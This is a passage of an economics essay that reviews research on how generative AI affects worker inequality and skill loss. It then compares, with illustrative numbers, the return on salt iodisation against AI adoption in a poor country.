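Most early experiments found that AI narrowed the gap between workers. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) explains that the customer-support assistant, which helped beginners most, had learned from the company's best agents. It passed their methods on to newcomers but offered little to the best agents themselves, whose work fell slightly in quality. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found a similar pattern in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, where weaker agents improved more in speed and customer ratings. According to Imas, AI closed about 75% of the gap between more and less educated people in the Argentine business exercise.

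Economy-wide data give a different impression. Imas reports that use of Anthropic's AI is concentrated among middle- and upper-wage office workers, and that managers in one survey used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line staff. If AI makes its users more productive, higher-paid workers should benefit more. Direct evidence on pay is weaker. A Danish study found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings through 2024, even among heavy users.

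Differences in who adopts AI can reconcile the two sets of results. In an experiment, researchers decide who gets AI and often show them how to use it, while in ordinary workplaces that decision falls to workers and their employers. Suppose AI raises output by 30% for low-paid workers who use it and by 15% for high-paid ones, but only 10% of the low-paid use it, compared with 50% of the high-paid. Average output then rises by 3% among the low-paid and 7.5% among the high-paid, so the gap between the groups widens even though AI helps low-paid users more.

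AI's effects also differ by occupation. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that AI could greatly help well-paid office work while barely affecting low-paid service jobs. An experiment in which everyone does the same task can't measure this difference. Training and cheaper tools could bring AI to more low-paid office staff, but would help cleaners less.

### When the user has to choose

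The Kenyan trial of an AI business adviser found no detectable average effect. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis and colleagues, reports that owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while stronger owners may have done over 15% better. The two groups acted on different advice, but they did not seem to ask different questions or receive different answers.

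How well a business was doing beforehand reflects its location and its owner's savings as well as the owner's ability, so this doesn't measure how AI interacts with IQ. The adviser also ran on GPT-4, a much weaker model than today's. But the contrast with Argentina makes sense, because participants there wrote an answer to a set problem and the AI could supply most of it. A Kenyan shopkeeper had to pick one suggestion from several and spend money on it. Argentina and China are middle-income countries, so Kenya is still the better guide to the places that most need nutrition programmes.

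Both effects appeared in a university debating competition, where AI made the weaker debaters' arguments clearer and improved the stronger debaters' rhetoric and rebuttals.

### Two models of AI and skill

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, explain such results by splitting ability into three parts. Implementation skill is being good at carrying out the work. Opportunity judgement is noticing what could be improved. Payoff judgement is knowing what to do with a result, as when a doctor who has the right diagnosis must choose a treatment. In a simple version of their model, the value a worker produces is:

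value = G × (B × s + θ/s)

- G is the number of improvements the worker can expect to notice, with later ones counting for less. It measures opportunity judgement.
- s is implementation skill.
- θ (theta) is the quality of the AI tool.
- B combines payoff judgement with how much each improvement is worth.

θ is divided by s because the tool does a fixed amount of work, which saves more effort for people who find that work hard. The table shows three workers, with B = 100 and θ = 20.

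| Worker | Value without AI | Value with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled (s = 1), notices 2 improvements | 200 | 240 |
| Half as skilled (s = 0.5), notices 2 | 100 | 180 |
| Skilled (s = 1), notices 3 | 300 | 360 |

AI cuts the gap due to implementation skill from 100 to 60. It raises the gap due to opportunity judgement from 100 to 120, although the worker with better judgement still produces exactly 50% more than the other skilled worker. AI's effect on the value of payoff judgement is less predictable. People put in less effort when they have a tool, and if their effort falls so much that they succeed less often, AI makes payoff judgement less valuable.

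Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb therefore expect AI to reduce inequality at first, by making up for weak implementation skill, and possibly to increase it later, as differences in judgement come to matter most. They think most AI experiments show the first stage, while computers, which widened pay gaps, may already have reached the second. This account is hard to test because it fits both a fall and a rise in inequality.

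They also expect people to stay in charge of complex work, because people can adapt, whereas an automated system's judgement has to be fixed in advance. AI agents have weakened that assumption since 2025, though they still struggle with tasks that depend on judgement.

In *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) set out two related models in which AI helps workers but never replaces them. In one, using AI takes special expertise, and AI progress increases the number of tasks where that expertise is useful. This progress tends to widen wage gaps, but if many people have the expertise, the gaps widen less and productivity rises more.

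Their other model concerns ordinary skills. AI changes which tasks a worker can do, and workers move to the tasks that pay best. Productivity depends heavily on tasks that few people can do, because these limit overall output, while wage inequality depends on how many workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks. For example, letting nurses use AI to make diagnoses in a region short of doctors removes a bottleneck, but letting thousands more people use it to write advertisements mostly adds competition where workers were already plentiful. Better AI can therefore raise productivity while inequality either rises or falls.

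Neither paper includes IQ. General ability probably contributes to all the skills they describe, so AI could make some of the benefits of a higher IQ less valuable and others more valuable.

### Does relying on AI weaken the skills needed to use it?

People who get answers from AI often do worse when they have to work without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant until the researchers removed it, without warning, for the last three problems. On those three, people who had used AI solved 57% and the others solved 74%.

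That first experiment exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying answers. A second experiment tested everyone before the AI was available and found a much smaller gap, with people given AI solving 71% and those without it solving 77%. Among those given AI, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The participants chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap. They also earned nothing extra for correct answers, and some may have stopped trying.

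*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found much the same with logic puzzles. When help became cheaper, people asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. People who reasoned more for themselves improved more.

Longer studies show that the design of the tool matters. Nearly 1,000 high-school students practised maths with an unrestricted chatbot, with a tutor that gave hints, or with no AI. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, reports that the chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users then scored 17% lower on an exam than students who had practised without AI. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no significant difference to exam scores. Riva and colleagues describe a trial with better results, in which 194 physics students learned more from an AI tutor, in less time,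 than from a well-designed class.

These are mostly failures to learn something new. Evidence that experienced people lose skills they already had is thinner. The best-known case comes from Poland, where doctors who had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies began using AI to spot precancerous growths. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports that they found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could be partly responsible.

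By contrast, customer-support agents kept some of the productivity they had gained from an AI assistant when it broke down. They had been adapting its suggestions and seeing how customers reacted, which may have taught them more than copying an answer would.

Losing a skill matters little if AI can always do the work, just as few people now need long division. It matters more if the person has to catch the AI's mistakes. In a trial of 52 software developers learning a new programming library, those with AI scored 50% on a later quiz and those without it scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. A three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers suggests that experience protects people from losing skills. AI improved junior lawyers' drafts the most, but on a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers who had used it did noticeably better than colleagues who had never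 had it.

Most of these studies lasted from minutes to weeks, and they measured particular skills rather than general intelligence. They give no reason to think that using AI would undo the benefits of iodine for a developing brain.

### What will ability earn in the 2040s?

A child whose mother gets enough iodine in 2026 will start work in about 2045. Correcting a moderate or severe deficiency raises adult earnings by an estimated 2–4%, but that estimate is based on people who worked before AI could do much.

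Human ability may earn less as AI takes on more skilled work. AI already matches or beats professionals on about two-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and this child will not start work for nearly twenty years. Employers may pay little for slightly better reasoning if software reasons better than anyone. Pay gaps could shrink well before that. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) model AI's effects on American workers and find that it narrows wage inequality whether progress is slow or rapid, mainly by making tasks simpler. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) add that when AI lowers the expertise an occupation requires, more people can compete for its jobs. Wages in that occupation then depend on whether productivity rises faster than the supply of workers.

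Autor (2024), by contrast, argues that tools usually amplify expertise and can be hazardous in untrained hands. The Kenyan results fit that view, as does an evaluation that Riva and colleagues describe. When using AI agents, the most skilled quarter of workers beat the agents alone in 74% of comparisons, and the least skilled quarter in 27%. The researchers judged skill from the same results, which exaggerates the difference.

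Good judgement may also become scarcer. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's gains depend on experts who trained before AI, and that firms are no longer training enough successors. It cites payroll data showing that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 16% relative to other workers. AI may not be the main cause, since Imas describes evidence that prospects in these occupations began to worsen before ChatGPT. But if Brookings is right, people who can still spot a bad AI answer could be very well paid in the 2040s.

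How AI affects the value of human ability depends largely on which tasks it takes over. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that pay rises when automation removes the easier parts of a job, because the remaining work takes more expertise, and falls when it removes the harder parts. An accountant could earn more if software took over data entry, but less if it made all the difficult decisions.

An IQ point will most likely raise pay by somewhat less than today's 1%. Most experiments show AI narrowing gaps between workers, and even in the model where AI rewards opportunity judgement, the percentage advantage only stays the same. But if AI also raises incomes, the gain in money need not shrink. A 4% rise on an income of $2,000 a year is worth $80, and so is a 2% rise if AI doubles that income to $4,000. The return to IQ may also change more slowly for farmers and manual workers in poor countries,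 whose jobs AI affects less directly.

This uncertainty is a poor reason to wait. A country that iodises its salt will have wasted only a small sum if ability turns out to earn nothing in 2045, whereas one that waits and finds that ability earns more can't repair brains that developed without enough iodine.

Much of the harm is unrelated to wages. Severe deficiency can leave a child deaf and unable to live independently, and no rise in national income makes up for that. Milder damage can make it harder to follow a doctor's instructions, help a child with homework or recognise a fraud, including one written by AI. People would still need those abilities even if machines did all the paid work.

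## Which route gives more, how soon, at what cost and to whom?

In a poor country with widespread iodine deficiency, each dollar spent on iodising salt might return $5 to $26, far more than a dollar spent on AI. But AI could add more in total, and decades sooner. These figures come from the example below, in which all numbers are illustrative.

| Assumption | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
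| Population | 100 million, of whom 45 million work | Invented |
| Output | $1,000 per person a year, or $100 billion | Invented |
| Workers' share of output | Half, or $50 billion | Close to the US share |
| Births affected by iodine deficiency | 30% | Invented |
| Gain from enough iodine | 4 IQ points per affected child | Estimate for moderate deficiency |
| Value of an IQ point | 1% of earnings | Middle estimate |
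| Cost of iodising salt | $0.05–0.10 per person, or $5–10 million a year | Published costs |

Ending the deficiency eventually raises average earnings by 30% × 4 × 1%, or 1.2%, which is $600 million a year. This assumes that the salt reaches every household, that the same number of children are born each year, and that wages don't grow.

### The wait for the gain

Iodine levels can rise fast. In four South African communities that GiveWell describes, median urinary iodine rose from 22 to 186 µg/L in the year after salt iodisation became law. Productivity gains take longer because the first protected children start work after about 18 years, and the last unprotected workers retire after about 65. In the example, the annual gain is only $26 million after 20 years and $281 million after 40, and it reaches $600 million in year 65.

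At $7.5 million a year, the middle of the cost range, the country spends $135 million before anyone earns more. The total gain exceeds the total cost about five years later. Some benefit may arrive earlier, as it seems to have for Danish teenagers, but the example doesn't include it.

Economists also count money in the future for less than money now, because people could invest today's money and have more later. They do this with a discount rate, *r*:

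value today = future gain ÷ (1 + r)^years

*Malnutrition and Hunger* (2008), a Copenhagen Consensus paper, shows how much the discount rate matters. If a treatment in infancy adds $2,000 a year to someone's earnings from age 21 to 50, the total is $60,000. At the time of treatment, those earnings are worth $22,356 at a 3% discount rate but only $9,207 at 6%.

In the imaginary country, one year of iodised salt costs $7.5 million and protects the babies born that year, who will make up one forty-seventh of the workforce. Together they earn about $12.8 million more in each of their 47 working years. These extra earnings are worth $193 million when discounted to the year of their birth at 3%, or $74 million at 6%. The table repeats the calculation with lower and higher values.

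| Case | IQ points gained | Earnings per point | Eventual gain in average earnings | Return per dollar at 3% | Return per dollar at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 0.5% | 0.3% | $6 | $2.50 |
| Middle | 4 | 1% | 1.2% | $26 | $10 |
| High | 7 | 3% | 6.3% | $135 | $52 |

The high case is unrealistic. It multiplies two upper estimates and implies that each affected child earns 21% more, whereas the natural experiments suggest 2–4%. The middle case assumes a 4% gain. A 2% gain would return $13 per dollar at the lower discount rate and $5 at the higher one.

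At the 3% rate, the programme would cover its cost if affected children gained only about 0.2 IQ points, and at the 6% rate, about 0.4 points. The main risk is that they gain nothing, which is possible where deficiency is mild.

Wage growth would raise the return. If wages grew by 3% a year, that growth would cancel a 3% discount rate, and the middle case would return $80 per dollar. But if AI halved the value of an IQ point, the return would also halve.

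### What iodised salt costs, and for how long

Published costs of salt iodisation run from 2 to 20 cents per person a year. GiveWell cites 2 to 10 cents for setting up and operating an iodisation plant, a range taken from a 1994 manual, but says it has very little information. The review *Salt Reduction and Iodine Fortification Policies Are Compatible* gives 6 cents or less. GAIN puts its own costs at 5 to 18 cents in four Asian and African countries, according to Founders Pledge's *Global Alliance for Improved Nutrition*. The 20-cent figure is a GAIN estimate for three countries in Anders (2015), in *How to raise the world's IQ, taken with a grain of salt*.

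Nutrition International's *The Need for Investment in Universal Salt Iodization* (2020) lists transport, marketing, testing and enforcement as costs on top of the plant. Small producers cost more to include because each one spreads the price of its equipment over less salt. *Malnutrition and Hunger* says that covering the last 30% of a population typically costs much more per person than covering the first 70%. Most countries already iodise salt, so new spending will mostly go on people who are hard to reach. But even at 20 cents per person, the middle case returns about $10 per dollar at 3% and $4 at 6%.

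Governments also have to keep paying. In Vietnam, 90% of households used iodised salt in 2005. The government then dropped the legal requirement, and Anders reports that coverage had fallen to 45% by 2015. Children who were already protected keep their gains, but babies born after such a lapse miss out.

Passing a law is not enough either. Ghana required iodised salt in 1996, yet GiveWell reports that a 2007 district survey still found moderate deficiency, apparently because small producers added too little iodine. *Iodine in Health and Disease* adds that weak institutions can leave poorer households without iodised salt.

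It is hard to tell how much charities contribute. GAIN believes it raised the share of Ethiopians getting iodised salt from 11% to 88%. GiveWell could not confirm GAIN's part in this, and its staff found on visits to salt mills that some details GAIN had given were wrong. Founders Pledge treats a decline in coverage in Vietnam after GAIN cut back its work there in 2016 as strong evidence that GAIN makes a difference, but by Anders's figures, coverage had already halved by then.

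### Why published estimates differ

*Malnutrition and Hunger* estimates that iodising salt returns $30 per dollar at a 3% discount rate and $12 at 6%. The calculation for 3% is short enough to check:

1. There are 24 births a year for every 1,000 people.
2. Ten per cent of pregnant women have goitre, and each of their children loses 15% of future earnings.
3. A lifetime's earnings are worth 11.18 times the country's yearly income per person, which is $370 (India's in 2000).
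4. The benefit is 0.024 × 10% × 15% × 11.18 × $370, or about $1.50 per person, and the salt costs 5 cents.

The 15% loss is the weakest assumption. If it were 2–4%, as the natural experiments suggest, the return would fall from $30 to $4–$8. Income matters just as much. With that smaller loss, the return would rise to $11–$21 in a country with an income of $1,000 per person, because the same percentage of earnings is worth more and salt costs about the same.

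The paper's estimate for adding iron to flour barely depends on the discount rate, because most of the benefit comes from adults who can do more physical work straight away. The estimate falls from $8 of benefit per dollar spent at a 3% rate to $7 at 6%.

Gorstein, Bagriansky and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the Health and Economic Benefits of Universal Salt Iodization Programs*, assume that iodine deficiency lowers a child's IQ by about 8 points and that each point raises earnings by 1.18%, a figure from eight low-income countries. They reduce the result by about a third, because young children's test scores only loosely predict their scores at 15. This leaves a loss of 6.1% of lifetime earnings, well above the 2–4% from natural experiments. They estimate that 4.8 million babies were still affected in 2019, at a cost of $12.5 billion. The number of babies is uncertain because it comes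 from modelled goitre rates, which include goitres with other causes but miss mild deficiency.

Africa has 36% of those babies but 7% of the dollar loss, while Europe has 12% of the babies and 38% of the loss. Europeans earn more, so they lose more dollars when their pay falls by the same percentage. A donor who wanted to prevent the largest dollar loss would therefore start in Europe, although an extra $50 a year matters far more to someone who earns $1,000 than to someone who earns much more.

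GiveWell avoids this problem by counting percentage changes in income. In March 2021 it estimated that salt iodisation does about seven times as much good per dollar as giving cash to poor people, slightly below its standard for funding, which is about ten times. GiveWell started from a 3.6% rise in wages and a cost of 10 cents per person, then deducted almost nine-tenths of the benefit because the evidence is weak, coverage is incomplete and the benefits may fade.

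The largest deduction is for a 50% chance that the charity's work makes no difference. Without that deduction, iodisation would be about 14 times as good as cash and would easily pass GiveWell's test. A government that iodises its own salt knows that its money is responsible, so the rating reflects the value of donating to these charities more than the value of iodine.

### AI in the same country

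Many people in poor countries can't use AI because they are not online. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people now use the internet and 2 billion don't. *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (王, 2026) reports that 32% of people in low-income countries are online, compared with 93% in high-income countries. In low-income countries, 57% of people aged ten and over have a mobile phone. These figures are a rough upper limit on AI use, because many people who are online don't use AI for work.

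Price is a bigger obstacle than mobile signal, since 97% of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network. ITU (2025) finds that fewer people use the internet where mobile data takes up a larger share of income. An international target is for basic broadband to cost less than 2% of average income, but TV Technology's *ITU* reports that mobile broadband is unaffordable in around 60% of low- and middle-income countries.

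For the imaginary country, the task-share formula multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the labour it saves on that work and by workers' share of output, which is half. The inputs below are assumptions except for the 18%, which is the estimate for American workers.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use AI | 10% (4.5 million) | 30% (13.5 million) |
| Share of their work that AI affects | 20% | 50% |
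| Labour saved on that work | 18% | 50% |
| Gain in output | 0.18%, or $180 million a year | 3.75%, or $3.75 billion a year |
| Gain per user | $40 a year | $278 a year |

The low case resembles cautious use of a chatbot, and the country could reach it within a year or two. The high case requires nearly everyone now online to use capable AI agents for half their work, which might take ten years. Even the low case could be too optimistic, because the AI adviser for Kenyan shopkeepers had no detectable effect on average profits.

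Suppose each user costs $100 a year:

- $25 for an AI subscription
- $55 for mobile data and a share of the price of a phone
- $5 for electricity
- $15 for training

The data allowance makes up $40 of the $55, and that $40 is twice the international target for a country with this income. All the other amounts are guesses. At $100 per user, AI costs $450 million in the low case, more than twice what it adds to output. In the high case, it costs $1.35 billion and returns about $2.80 for each dollar spent.

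People who already have a phone and data need only the subscription and training. For them the low case roughly breaks even, and the high case returns about $7 per dollar spent. But if the subscription cost $20 a month, the full cost would be $315 a year, more than the gain even in the high case.

Low wages make it hard for AI to pay for itself here. The average worker in this country earns about $1,100 a year, so an hour saved is worth perhaps 50 cents, but the computing power that saves it costs much the same as in a rich country. Well-paid office workers will therefore find AI worth buying long before farmers do. This could change if the price of AI keeps halving every six months, because phones and data would soon become the main expense. AI could also become worth buying where one subscription serves many people, such as when a nurse uses it to treat a whole village.

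### Return per dollar and total gain

The table compares a year of spending on each route, using the middle case for iodine. AI's gains arrive in the year the country pays for them, so the discount rate doesn't affect them.

| One year of spending | Cost | Value of the gain | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodised salt | $7.5 million | $193 million at 3%, $74 million at 6% | $26 or $10 |
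| AI, low case | $450 million | $180 million | $0.40 |
| AI, high case | $1.35 billion | $3.75 billion | $2.80 |

The $7.5 million for iodised salt would buy AI for 75,000 workers. In the high case, those workers would produce $21 million more, which is much less than iodine adds at either discount rate. So someone with a few million dollars to spend should spend it on iodised salt.

But the country couldn't usefully spend $1.35 billion on iodine, because once the salt contains enough, adding more brings no benefit and may do harm. In the high case, AI returns much less per dollar, but the country can usefully spend 180 times as much on it. After costs, AI therefore leaves the country $2.4 billion better off, compared with at most $186 million from iodine.

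Within nutrition, too, the programme with the higher return per dollar has the smaller total benefit. *Malnutrition and Hunger* estimates that extending iodised salt to 380 million more people would cost $19 million a year and bring benefits of $570 million. Teaching mothers about breastfeeding and infant diets would cost $798 million and bring benefits of $10 billion, which is less than half as much per dollar. The larger benefit is also less certain because it depends on changing people's habits, and according to the paper, some such programmes have had little or no effect.

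A government can pursue both iodine and AI, since the salt would cost less than 1% of what AI costs in the high case. Workers who gain from AI have a reason to pay for it themselves, but children benefit from iodised salt before they are born, so someone else has to make sure it is in the shops.

| | Ending iodine deficiency | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the yearly gain | 0.15–0.6% of output | 0.2–3.75% of output |
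| Delay | 18 years to the first gain, 65 to the full gain | A year or two for the low case, perhaps ten years for the high case |
| Yearly cost | $5–10 million | $450 million to $1.35 billion |
| Reach | Almost everyone who eats salt, though remote and poor households may miss out | Mainly the third of people who are online, especially office workers |
| Certainty | High that moderate and severe deficiency do harm, moderate on the size of the gain | Low in poor countries, where there have been few trials |
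| Can the gain be repeated? | No, and the country must keep paying to preserve it | Yes, for as long as AI improves and other bottlenecks allow |
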